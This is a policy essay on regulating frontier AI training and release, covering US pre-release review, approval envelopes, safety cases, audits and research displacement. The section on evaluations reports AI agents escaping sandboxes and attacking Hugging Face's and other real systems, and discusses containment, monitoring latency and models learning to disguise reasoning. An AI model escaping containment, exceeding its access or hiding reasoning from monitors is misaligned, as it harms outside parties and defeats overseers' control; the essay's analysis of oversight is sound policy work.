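The American government began trying a time limit of its own in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order directs officials to design a voluntary framework for AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests.

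The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. It neither requires the government to reach a decision nor specifies what happens after 30 days. Formally, a developer could go ahead whatever officials thought, so the 30-day limit is even weaker than a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks, and that developers may decline to take part.

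In practice the government had more power than the order suggests. In his Hyperdimensional essay that June, Dean Ball called the scheme a de facto system of involuntary licensing. The administration had already made Anthropic withdraw its latest model from the public, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Because there was no standard for what was safe enough, Ball expected officials to keep refusing general releases.

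He also thought that delay was unusually expensive in AI, because developers recover much of the cost of a model in its first few months, before competitors catch up. He argued that delay could even make models less safe, because developers improve their safeguards by seeing how large numbers of people use the models. He wrote that the essay does not represent the views of his employer, OpenAI.

His prediction was too strong. De Mooy, writing in August, put the shutdown of Anthropic's models at nineteen days and GPT-5.6's restricted release at two weeks. Both restrictions ended without a published standard. The White House finished its framework that month but had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Ball was right that companies could not know what would satisfy officials, and without a standard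 they could not predict how long they would wait.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable, but she objects that nobody defined when the review period for GPT-5.6 began, what could extend it, or what would happen when it ended. She wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Each review would end in one of five ways: permission, permission with conditions, limited release, a time-limited delay to gather evidence, or a legal restriction. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority.

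This would work much like the FDA's 30-day rule, with the legal restriction replacing the clinical hold. It would be a clear improvement on private pressure from the White House. But the "bounded delay" would need a firm limit of its own, or officials could use it to put off the deadline indefinitely.

Deciding when the clock should start is also harder for a model than for a drug. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that drug regulation assumes an identifiable product, usually a molecule, and established ways to measure its risks. A developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools halfway through the 30 days. The clock should restart if a change substantially raises the model's score on a dangerous-capability test, but not for every bug fix.

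### Whether silence should permit irreversible risks

Permission by default is easiest to defend when someone can reverse the result. The FDA can halt a drug trial, a court can break up a merged company, and a crew can take down a tower. Nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them, or a pathogen once it has spread.

The incentive model's invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that a month's delay reduces a project's value of 50 by 5%, or 2.5, and that another month of review would reveal any danger. If the possible harm is 1,000, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is above 0.25%. If the possible harm is 10,000,000, the threshold falls to one in four million, and a reviewer's failure to read the file is no evidence that the risk is below that.

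Permission by default would also reward developers for overloading the reviewer. A developer could send 5,000 pages of test results just before a holiday, or file ten applications at once, and wait for the deadline to pass. The reviewer's best defence would be to refuse applications as a precaution, which would harm honest applicants too.

Even so, there is a serious case for letting dangerous-looking projects proceed if the agency misses its deadline. If nothing can start without explicit approval, an agency can block work forever without giving a reason or issuing a decision that researchers could challenge in court. Officials could use that power against a company they disliked. Delay can also increase danger, since a model that finds software flaws may help defenders repair them. And the government controls the size of the agency, so it seems unfair to hold up researchers because the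 agency is understaffed.

These are good reasons to penalize the agency for being late, but not to expose the public to an irreversible risk that nobody has examined. For the most dangerous work, the project should wait for a decision and the agency should face the penalty. The agency might have to refund the fee, explain the delay to Congress and pass the file to a named senior official, who would have ten days to decide. If the official also missed the deadline, a court could order a decision.

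The default could then depend on the tier of review and on whether anyone could undo the harm:

| Project | Time limit | If no decision comes |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | None | No decision is needed |
| Fine-tuning on BDL-1 data | 10 working days | Work may start |
| Frontier model that stays on the developer's servers | 30 days | Release may go ahead |
| Frontier model with downloadable weights and a listed dangerous capability | 60 days | Release must wait, and a senior official decides |
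| Fine-tuning on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data, or a frontier agent that trains its successor | 60 days | Work must wait, and a senior official decides |

The line between the two kinds of release is the most debatable. Anthropic's nineteen-day shutdown showed that a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so De Mooy's default to release is reasonable for such models. But withdrawing a model cannot undo a cyberattack already carried out with it. A model should move to the stricter rule if early tests show that it could cause a catastrophe within days of its release.

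Strict rules for the highest tier are fair only if few projects fall into it. Suppose the office with 7,500 hours handles 30 projects that need 150 hours each and 300 that need a five-hour check. It would use 6,000 hours and keep 1,500 in reserve for busy periods. It would handle 130 more submissions than before, and the most dangerous ones would get nearly four times as much review time.

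## Approving a program of work instead of each experiment

An office can spend 150 hours on a dangerous project only if a "project" is much bigger than one experiment. A frontier laboratory constantly starts training runs and agent tests. If one laboratory started 1,000 experiments a week, the reviewers, with 7,500 hours a year between them, would have less than nine minutes for each, even if they did nothing else.

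Waiting for approval could do more damage than the workload. Researchers often plan an experiment based on the last result. If a team needs 20 experiments in a row and each approval takes ten working days, it will spend 200 working days waiting, most of a year. It can't submit all 20 at once, because it doesn't yet know what the later ones will be.

Reviewing only finished models would take less work, but it would still depend on staff. OpenAI's June blueprint would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline for evaluating it. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to enforce it. Reviewing only finished models would also be too late for dangers that arise during training.

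Program approval avoids both problems by giving one approval to a line of work, within stated limits.

### Program approval in biology and medicine

An American laboratory that keeps anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. The registration lasts up to three years and specifies the pathogens, the rooms, the people and the kinds of work. Scientists can design their own experiments within those limits, but the laboratory must amend its registration before it adds a pathogen or a room. A few experiments still need separate approval, such as those that make a pathogen resistant to a drug doctors use against it.

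Registration did not prevent an army laboratory in Utah from shipping live anthrax for years. Its staff thought they had killed the spores with radiation, and registration was no substitute for checking that they had. The Defense Department discovered the problem in 2015.

Institutional assurances are a weaker kind of program approval. A university promises the federal health department that it will follow the Common Rule in all its federally funded research on people, and renews the promise every five years. IRBs still review the individual studies. The GAO investigators who exposed Coast IRB also obtained an assurance for a company that did not exist.

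In medicine, a master protocol lets researchers test several treatments in one trial and add others later. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first COVID-19 patient in March 2020, nine days after its organisers drafted the protocol. By June it had shown that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated patients by about a third. As the pandemic went on, the organisers added other treatments. Each needed an amendment, but the consent procedures, data systems and comparison group could stay the same.

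### An approval envelope for AI

An *approval envelope* is a set of limits within which a laboratory can run any experiment without seeking further approval. The example below would give six months' approval to a company that trains coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| | Limit |
|---|---|
| Compute | 10^25 operations in any run and 10^26 in total |
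| Capability | No more than a set margin above the company's best reviewed model, on listed tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Hazardous domains | No BDL-3 or BDL-4 data, and no training for listed hazardous abilities |
| Live-system access | No internet, no working passwords and no power to change the company's own training code |
| Containment | An isolated network that an outside team has tested, and a stop command that works within a minute |

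The company would repeat the capability tests during each run. Under its first safety framework, OpenAI planned to run new tests at least every time effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms, doubled, according to a commentary titled *openai preparedness framework*. A run that grew from 10^24 to 10^25 effective operations would double three times, so this schedule would not be much of a burden.

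An existing model is a practical yardstick for capability because engineers can compare test scores without arguing over what "highly capable" means. Since August 2026, OpenAI's stricter monitoring has covered all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

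The limits should be public, though the tests can stay secret. De Mooy points out that the American government has long published the encryption strengths that trigger export controls while keeping its assessment methods classified. Secret tests would also make it harder for a company to train a model to get the right score.

A single measure of capability would be easier to enforce, but nobody has a good one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a shared threshold based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are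 hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without any change in its perplexity.

#### Three changes to the program

Suppose the team replaces its optimiser and runs 300 more small experiments. If the total compute stays below 10^26 operations, the team has crossed no limit, so it records the change and carries on.

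If a model exceeds the capability margin halfway through a run, the team must pause the run and ask for a new review. Reviewers already know the program, so they can focus on whether its safeguards are strong enough for a more capable model.

Finally, the team wants to let its agents work for three days at a time instead of thirty minutes. This would be a mistake, even though it crosses none of the five limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the company's earlier evaluations had missed. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

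The specimen therefore needs a sixth limit, on running time. Reviewers will never think of every limit in advance, so the work should also go back to them after an unexpected type of failure.

Limits that are too tight would bring back the original problem. If 2% of the laboratory's 52,000 experiments a year crossed a limit, reviewers would receive 1,040 requests from one company. At 0.1%, they would receive 52. It makes sense to start with a small envelope and widen it as evidence accumulates. OpenAI took a similar approach in August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

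### Regulating a company's totals

Regulators could instead limit how a company divides up its computing power, without approving any particular program. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They want to slow the most capable systems in order to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The figures are only examples:

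1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. Companies could, for instance, have to spend all their compute on running existing models for customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute, with 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety work.
3. A cap on the models that companies use to automate AI research. They could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A ceiling on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk a month, as judged by independent assessors.

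They would generally introduce the options in this order but would choose the second or third. They regard the fourth as the ideal.

#### Why publication replaces labels

The second option seems to require someone to decide which research counts as safety work, which is often impossible. An interpretability tool might help one engineer find a model's hidden goal and help another make the model more capable. The company would also have a reason to call all its research "safety".

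Lifland and colleagues would instead require the company to publish all the code and outputs from its safety compute, with limited exceptions, and have auditors check that it does. The company could still use that compute to improve its products, but its competitors would get the improvements too. Outsiders could also spot egregious abuses.

This is a clever solution, although publishing a better training method could help careless developers as well as careful ones. Some material, such as hazardous biology, would also have to stay secret, so someone would still need to decide what to withhold. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, encourages companies to publish more about the science of AI progress but opposes legally requiring it. It would require disclosure only about matters such as risk management and incidents.

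#### What totals miss

A rule on totals leaves researchers free to choose their experiments, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous experiments from harmless ones. If both minimum shares apply to a company's whole computing supply, 5% remains for private research. A company with a million GPUs could use 50,000 of them for private research, which is plenty for a dangerous project. The rule would therefore still need something like an envelope for the remaining 5%.

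The nine-month rule depends on when a model finished training. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that this date is hard to define. A company could, for example, keep making small changes to an old model. Lorica doubts a related proposal that companies release a model to the public for three to nine months before using it for internal research. Public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a laboratory's own tools and training systems.

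A company that stayed just under the 1% ceiling would create a risk of about 11% over a year. If five companies each did so and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 45%. A much lower ceiling would be better, but assessors cannot reliably measure such small risks. Lifland and colleagues admit that subjective assessments would also leave more room for government malice or incompetence.

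Any limit on American companies' research could help their Chinese competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. On those estimates, restrictions on compute or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

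Fist and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Progress, propose setting thresholds for dangerous automated research. The government would encourage companies to move resources into safer research or wider use of existing models only after they crossed a threshold. This is closer to the envelope, and it would leave most companies alone.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, to training.

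In a safety case for a run, a developer might claim that the model will not harm anyone outside the laboratory. The developer would then need evidence that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could stop it in time. If each safeguard had a 5% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all three would fail together about once in 8,000 attempts. But if one configuration error disabled both the isolation and the monitoring, the figure could be nearer one in 400. A good reviewer would therefore look for single faults that could disable more than one safeguard.

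OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automatic graders, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training.

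Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The company would consider safety cases and incidents in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run. That would give managers more personal reason not to approve a dangerous run, but everyone with a veto would still work for the company.

A training run is a sensible unit for approval because it can contain thousands of small experiments. The hard part is making a good safety argument. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the plan would be enough but thought fully implementing it would be a huge improvement.

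By November, OpenAI also required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These stages resemble a series of envelopes, each with different access and safeguards.

### Evaluations that reached outside systems

The incidents of 2026 are a useful test of program approval. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. After an escape in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating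 its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

A written envelope alone would probably not have prevented any of this. The companies did not intend their models to reach those systems, so they could honestly have promised "no internet access", and a reviewer would have approved it. The mistake was in the technical set-up, which the reviewer would never have seen. An envelope helps only if someone verifies the containment before work starts and again whenever the network changes.

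OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. It also monitors the models, because the July incident showed that a sandbox was not enough. Its new control system can stop a workload's output within 35 seconds of a command.

However, the stop command may come long after the problem begins. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they must pause the work. An agent could do a lot of damage in that hour. The specimen envelope should therefore limit the total time from the first warning to the shutdown, as well as the time the stop command takes to work.

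After a breach, reviewers can reasonably return to reviewing each piece of work for a while. OpenAI did this in August, when it checked individual workloads before letting them resume. It gave priority to moving safety research into secure environments. The extra security caused significant costs and delays. A regulator should suspend only the work that relies on the failed safeguard, unlike the federal office that stopped thousands of faultless medical studies around 1998.

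Even Lorica supports specific security requirements for training, but independent verification may be harder to get. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that OpenAI's outside assessors cannot read its internal messages. A team checking containment could manage with less than full employee access, but it would need the network's configuration, a capable model to attack the network with, and a legal right to enter that the company could not withdraw.

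## Checking afterwards: audits and random sampling

In a retrospective audit, reviewers check work after it has begun, for example by inspecting a laboratory's containment. They can review every project or only a sample, and researchers can keep working in the meantime. Some critics of IRBs want such checks, along with penalties, to replace much of prior approval.

### The case against approval in advance

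Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology, broadens the argument in Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?*, where he treats IRBs as one example of a common pattern. After a disaster, a government creates a review process that works well enough at first. When another disaster happens, people conclude that the review should have been stricter. Loosening the rules later is very hard because it looks like indifference to safety.

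Crawford attributes this to one-sided blame, as in the earlier model of the reviewer's incentives. Lawsuits can have a similar effect. American agencies must write statements describing the environmental effects of their major projects, and opponents can sue if a statement lacks detail. Crawford reports that the early statements had fewer than ten typed pages, while those from 2013 to 2017 averaged 586 pages, not counting appendices.

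Crawford offers several alternatives. In the early twentieth century, a change in liability law made it easier for injured factory workers to win compensation. This gave employers a financial reason to make their factories safer, and Crawford says injury rates eventually fell by around 90%. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission bans a few very dangerous products, requires tests for some others and manages recalls, but it doesn't review products before they go on sale. Crawford doesn't claim that liability would solve every problem, and he lists restaurant inspections, building codes and driving licences as systems he would like to understand better.

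Building codes and driving licences usually involve prior approval, through a permit or a test. These examples suggest that approval is bearable when applicants know exactly what the standard is.

Crawford's history of drug regulation also contains a good argument against relying on later checks. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a toxic chemical similar to antifreeze. The FDA had no power to review drugs before they went on sale, so it sent hundreds of agents to track the medicine down. They recovered about 95% of it, but more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring a safety review before sale, with automatic approval if the FDA did not answer within 60 days. Crawford sees little sign that this system did much harm, and he objects mainly to the stricter one that has developed since 1962.

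### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter and Ezell analyse the kind of system that Crawford criticises, without judging whether it is the best way to regulate drugs. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a veto that depends on the results. The veto gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly. A company that will need approval for its next drug also has a reason to behave well now.

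Regulators may lose some of this influence once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. This suggests that companies may not cooperate fully with checks after release.

Approval regulation works only if the regulator can identify the product and its maker, measure the risks, and notice when someone skips the process. Drugs meet these conditions fairly well. Insurers, for example, generally won't pay for an unapproved treatment, so a company would struggle to sell one in secret.

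AI meets these conditions less well. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous testing and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Someone could also steal and use an unreleased model, whereas an abandoned drug poses little danger in a laboratory. An effective system might therefore have to require approval for some training runs as well as for releases. Data centre operators could help regulators detect the largest runs, but small laboratories would be harder to monitor if training became cheap.

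Carpenter and Ezell think that lighter rules could help create the missing conditions. The FDA started in 1906 with the power to inspect drugs and remove them from the market, and developed its methods over most of a century. But Carpenter and Ezell recognise that gradual learning is risky if the worst harms occur early and are hard to escape.

Audits have an advantage over advance review on questions of fact. Before a training run, a reviewer can only ask how much computing the team expects to use, but an auditor can find out afterwards how much it used. The lack of good tests for catastrophic risk is not a reason to prefer audits, because auditors need such tests as much as reviewers do to tell whether a model is dangerous.

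### How audits deter violations

Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a rule. If auditors have a probability p of catching the violation and the penalty is F, the expected penalty is pF. A company that cares only about money will obey when pF is greater than G. If cheating saves $1 million and the chance of detection is 3%, the penalty must be more than about $33 million to deter it.

A regulator can therefore audit fewer projects if it raises the penalty, but only up to what the offender can pay. A laboratory with $5 million in assets would face an expected loss of at most $150,000 at the same 3% rate. Protecting whistleblowers raises the chance of detection more cheaply than hiring more auditors. Higher penalties and whistleblower protection do little to prevent honest mistakes, since a researcher who doesn't realise she is breaking a rule has no reason to weigh the penalty.

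### What a clean sample shows

Suppose auditors choose 300 projects at random from 10,000 and find no violations. If 1% of the projects had broken the rules, the chance of 300 clean results would be about 0.99^300, or 5%. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. As a shortcut, they can estimate this limit by dividing three by the sample size.

That result would be reassuring about careless record-keeping. It is much less reassuring about catastrophic risk, because 1% of 10,000 projects is 100 projects.

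Now suppose that exactly five projects break the rules. Each has a 3% chance of being in the sample, so the auditors have only a 14% chance (1 − 0.97^5) of catching at least one. To raise this to 95%, they would have to audit about 4,500 projects.

Weighting the sample towards hazardous work is far more efficient. Suppose that factual filters, such as the use of listed biological data, pick out 500 projects. The auditors check 250 of these and 50 of the remaining 9,500, which keeps the total at 300. Their chance of catching at least one violator then depends on how good the filters are:

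| Violators among the 500 filtered projects | Purely random sample | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the five | 14% | 94% |
| One of the five | 14% | 51% |
| None | 14% | 3% |

Even a mediocre filter is much better than none, but one that misses every violator is worse than none. The 50 random checks give auditors some chance of discovering this failure, though probably not in the first year. These figures also depend on the assumption that auditors recognise every violation in the projects they examine.

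### Random and targeted checks in practice

Some universities audit studies after an IRB has approved them. Staff at Ohio State University use a spreadsheet's random function to choose which active studies to audit, according to the university's *Five questions with Meliha Rahmani* (2021). The University of Virginia also looks for warning signs, such as an inexperienced team or inadequate paperwork. Florida State University's *Post Approval Compliance Monitoring* includes checks on whether a study is still in the right review tier.

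The best model for auditing catastrophic-risk work comes from the University of Pittsburgh. *The ins and outs of Pitt's IRB monitoring program* reports that IRB leaders ordered audits of all 10 to 15 gene-transfer studies because these were high-risk and enrolled few people. When there are so few high-risk studies, auditors can check every study instead of a sample.

The results of these programmes give little evidence about which method works best. Virginia's auditors reviewed 93 studies in 2023 and mostly found minor deviations, according to the University of Virginia's *IRB-HSR Post-Approval Monitoring Summary* (2024). They had chosen some studies at random and others because of complaints or earlier problems, so the overall result doesn't describe either group on its own. Institutions generally don't share their audit findings, according to *A paired training curriculum and internal monitoring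 program*. The veterans' hospitals are a useful exception because they have published national figures.

*'Screening audit' as a quality assurance tool* describes a programme that began with a quick screening audit and then fully audited the doubtful cases. Of the 29 studies that were fully audited, 18 had major or critical problems. Twelve of the 29 were selected because their researchers had not responded to the screening, and seven of those twelve had major or critical problems. Failure to respond may therefore be a good reason to examine a study more closely, though the numbers are tiny and there was no comparison with randomly chosen studies.

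A randomised trial of monitoring methods gives stronger evidence that checking fewer records can work. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* compared monitors who checked nearly every patient in a clinical trial with monitors who checked about a third, depending on the risk. Both groups found problems in just over 60% of the patients they checked. Later audits of the consent process found problems in 7.0% of the cases the extensive monitors had thought clean, against 8.7% for the risk-adapted monitors. But errors this common will turn up in almost any sample, so the trial is weak evidence of how well sampling would find five violators in 10,000.

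Research on taxes and workplace safety supports using both random and targeted checks. In a Danish experiment that Henrik Kleven and colleagues published in 2011, the tax authority audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero on income that employers or banks also reported, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Audited taxpayers declared more self-reported income the next year.

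David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson found in 2012 that random safety inspections in California reduced injuries by about 9%. In a 2023 study of a federal programme, the same researchers estimated that inspectors could have prevented more than twice as many serious injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would help most. This targeting relies on a long record of past injuries. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so auditors would have to choose projects using the same filters that sort them into tiers.

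### When an audit comes too late

Audits are enough when someone can repair or contain the harm and the responsible party can pay for it. Factory liability roughly met these conditions. Compensation could not bring back a dead worker, but each accident was limited, and the employer usually stayed in business and could pay and fix the machine. If a researcher wrongly certifies that her survey is exempt, the university can stop the study, delete the data and discipline her.

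Neither condition holds for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets plans an experiment that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected payment is at most $2 million, because it cannot pay more than it owns. If a $5 million precaution would remove the risk, the developer would expect to save money by skipping it. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the policy's limit. The FDA's agents recovered most of the poisonous antibiotic, but no auditor can recover a pathogen that has spread or model weights that people have copied.

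For this kind of work, a reviewer should decide before the danger begins. Audits are still necessary after approval, as the army laboratory's anthrax shipments showed. Early audits can also prevent harm. Checking a training run in its first week, for example, may reveal a broken safeguard while the model is still too weak to exploit it.

### Records that auditors could check

The Danish experiment suggests that auditors should look for records that the researcher doesn't control. If a training plan specifies 10^25 operations and the cloud provider's logs show three times as many, the auditor can detect the excess without relying on anyone's memory. A frontier developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to confirm its figures, so auditors might have to compare its logs with its electricity use and chip purchases.

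Compute logs show the size of a run but not its purpose, so auditors would also need records of who used hazardous data and whether the team changed its training plan after approval.

Incident reports are harder to interpret, because a laboratory that reports nothing may be very safe or very secretive. An auditor could compare the reports with alerts from the laboratory's own monitoring system. If the system raised 40 serious alerts in a year and the laboratory reported one incident, the auditor should find out what happened in the other 39 cases.

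None of this should require every machine learning researcher to keep special records. For exempt projects, an auditor could check a few signed forms against the code, data descriptions and computing bills that most teams already have.

#### Disclosures on automated research

The quarterly filings in ARI's plan would give auditors regular figures on how far AI systems have taken over AI research. ARI based them on the quarterly accounts and prompt notices of major events that American public companies file. AI companies now hold most of the evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private.

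Companies' own estimates, such as how many researcher hours their AI systems replaced, would only supplement figures that an examiner can verify. Each filing would also describe human oversight. It would have to show, for example, whether people can step in before the company uses an AI system's output and whether that output arrives slowly enough for them to assess it.

The percentage of outputs that humans review could mislead on its own. Suppose agents make 50,000 changes to a company's code in a week, five of which would weaken its security. If people review a random 1%, they have about a 5% chance of seeing any of the five. A company could also raise its percentage by reviewing thousands of trivial changes. It would be better to report separately how many changes to security systems and training code a person examined.

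A suspicious filing, an incident or a whistleblower could lead to a special examination. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, but not for truthful disclosures or errors corrected in good faith. This is sensible, because a company that expected punishment for admitting how much research it had automated would have a strong reason to hide it. Most filings would remain confidential, so the public would depend on the government to act on what it learned.

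#### Illinois's annual audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that it goes further than California's and New York's laws by requiring an independent audit every year. A large frontier developer must hire an auditor from January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

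Under the bill as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, auditors can see unredacted documents, though the company may make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The auditors must report material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The industry group TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). This is partly true, since an auditor has to decide whether a company has "substantially complied". But much of the work is factual, such as checking whether the company ran the tests it promised.

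The bigger weakness is that a company can pass an audit by keeping the promises in a poor safety framework. For example, it could promise only one easy test of whether its model can help design viruses, and then run that test. Under ARI's plan, government examiners would also judge the framework itself, and could not delegate that judgement to private auditors.

An annual audit is also slow. If violations are spread evenly through the year, the average one will be six months old when the year ends, before the auditor starts writing the report. Illinois separately requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reporting is more useful in an emergency, but it applies only after something has gone badly wrong.

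Finally, the penalties are too small to deter a rich company. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so its first fine would be less than a day's revenue. Even with bad publicity and repeated fines, skipping a safeguard to launch a week earlier could still be profitable. A maximum of 1% of annual revenue would be a better deterrent. That would be $5 million for the smallest of these companies and $200 million for one with revenue of $20 billion.

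## When strict review moves research out of sight

A company can avoid a rule it finds too burdensome, without breaking it, by doing the same work where the rule doesn't apply. *Displacement* is the movement of research to people, firms or countries that a review does not cover. Researchers can hand a project to a private firm, take it abroad, redesign it to fall just below a threshold, or carry it out in secret. They can also abandon it, which removes its benefits along with its risks. A board's own records show very little of this.

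### A trial without a review board

One vaccine researcher used a private firm, a foreign site and secrecy. KFF Health News' *Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S.* reports that in 2013 William Halford, a professor at Southern Illinois University, injected at least eight herpes patients with a virus he had created, in two hotels near his laboratory. In 2016, having failed to secure federal funding or an IRB, he ran a trial on the Caribbean island of St Kitts with 20 participants, most of them Americans who flew in for their injections.

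The university at first denied responsibility because Halford had formed a separate company to run the trial, as KFF Health News' *Unregulated Herpes Experiments Expose ‘Black Hole’ Of Accountability* reports. Several participants later complained of side effects.

This is an anecdote about a rare event. Former FDA commissioner Robert Califf could not think of another case in which American researchers had gone abroad without setting up a review board, according to KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*. The case also does not show that American review was too strict, since a board might have been right to refuse approval.

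The FDA can also discourage such trials because it will not approve a drug for sale unless an IRB or a foreign equivalent reviewed its trials. A company that avoids review abroad therefore has trouble selling the drug at home. An AI developer that moved abroad could publish its model's weights for anyone to download without such approval.

Research more often falls outside the Common Rule because it is privately funded, since each university chooses whether to extend the rule to work without federal money. In June 2025 OHRP said it would remove the box universities check to extend the rule from its forms, according to JD Supra. Research outside the rule still has to follow state law and university policy. The advisers JD Supra quotes want simpler review for unfunded minimal-risk studies but would still send anything riskier to a full board.

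### Moving between hospitals and countries

Research can also move towards lenient institutions without anyone planning it. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* compared 46 hospitals that took part in the international PARITY study with 21 that did not. Boards at the participating hospitals were more likely to waive consent (82% against 47%) and less likely to require a legal review (24% against 52%). The two groups needed a full board meeting about equally often.

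These figures are consistent with strict requirements driving hospitals out of the study, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways, such as staffing. Six of the 21 non-participants also gave no answer about consent waivers.

Evidence about researchers who move to another country is weaker. *Policy driven changes in animal research practices* reports a Dutch survey that asked 271 researchers whether they would consider moving if their animal experiments were no longer allowed where they worked. About 46% said yes and 23% said maybe. Many of those who were reluctant to move said they would collaborate with institutes abroad instead, which would still move part of the research. But considering a move is much easier than making one, and the survey asked about a ban, which gives researchers more reason to leave than a two-month review does.

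### What happened to dangerous pathogen research

In October 2014 the US government paused its funding for experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause covered every federal agency, so a researcher could not take a blocked project from one agency to another. But neither the pause nor the policies that followed covered privately funded research, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) explains.

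Only four projects went through the federal health department's special review between 2017 and 2024. Yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the policy misses most of this work. The survey cannot show whether anyone redesigned an experiment to avoid review.

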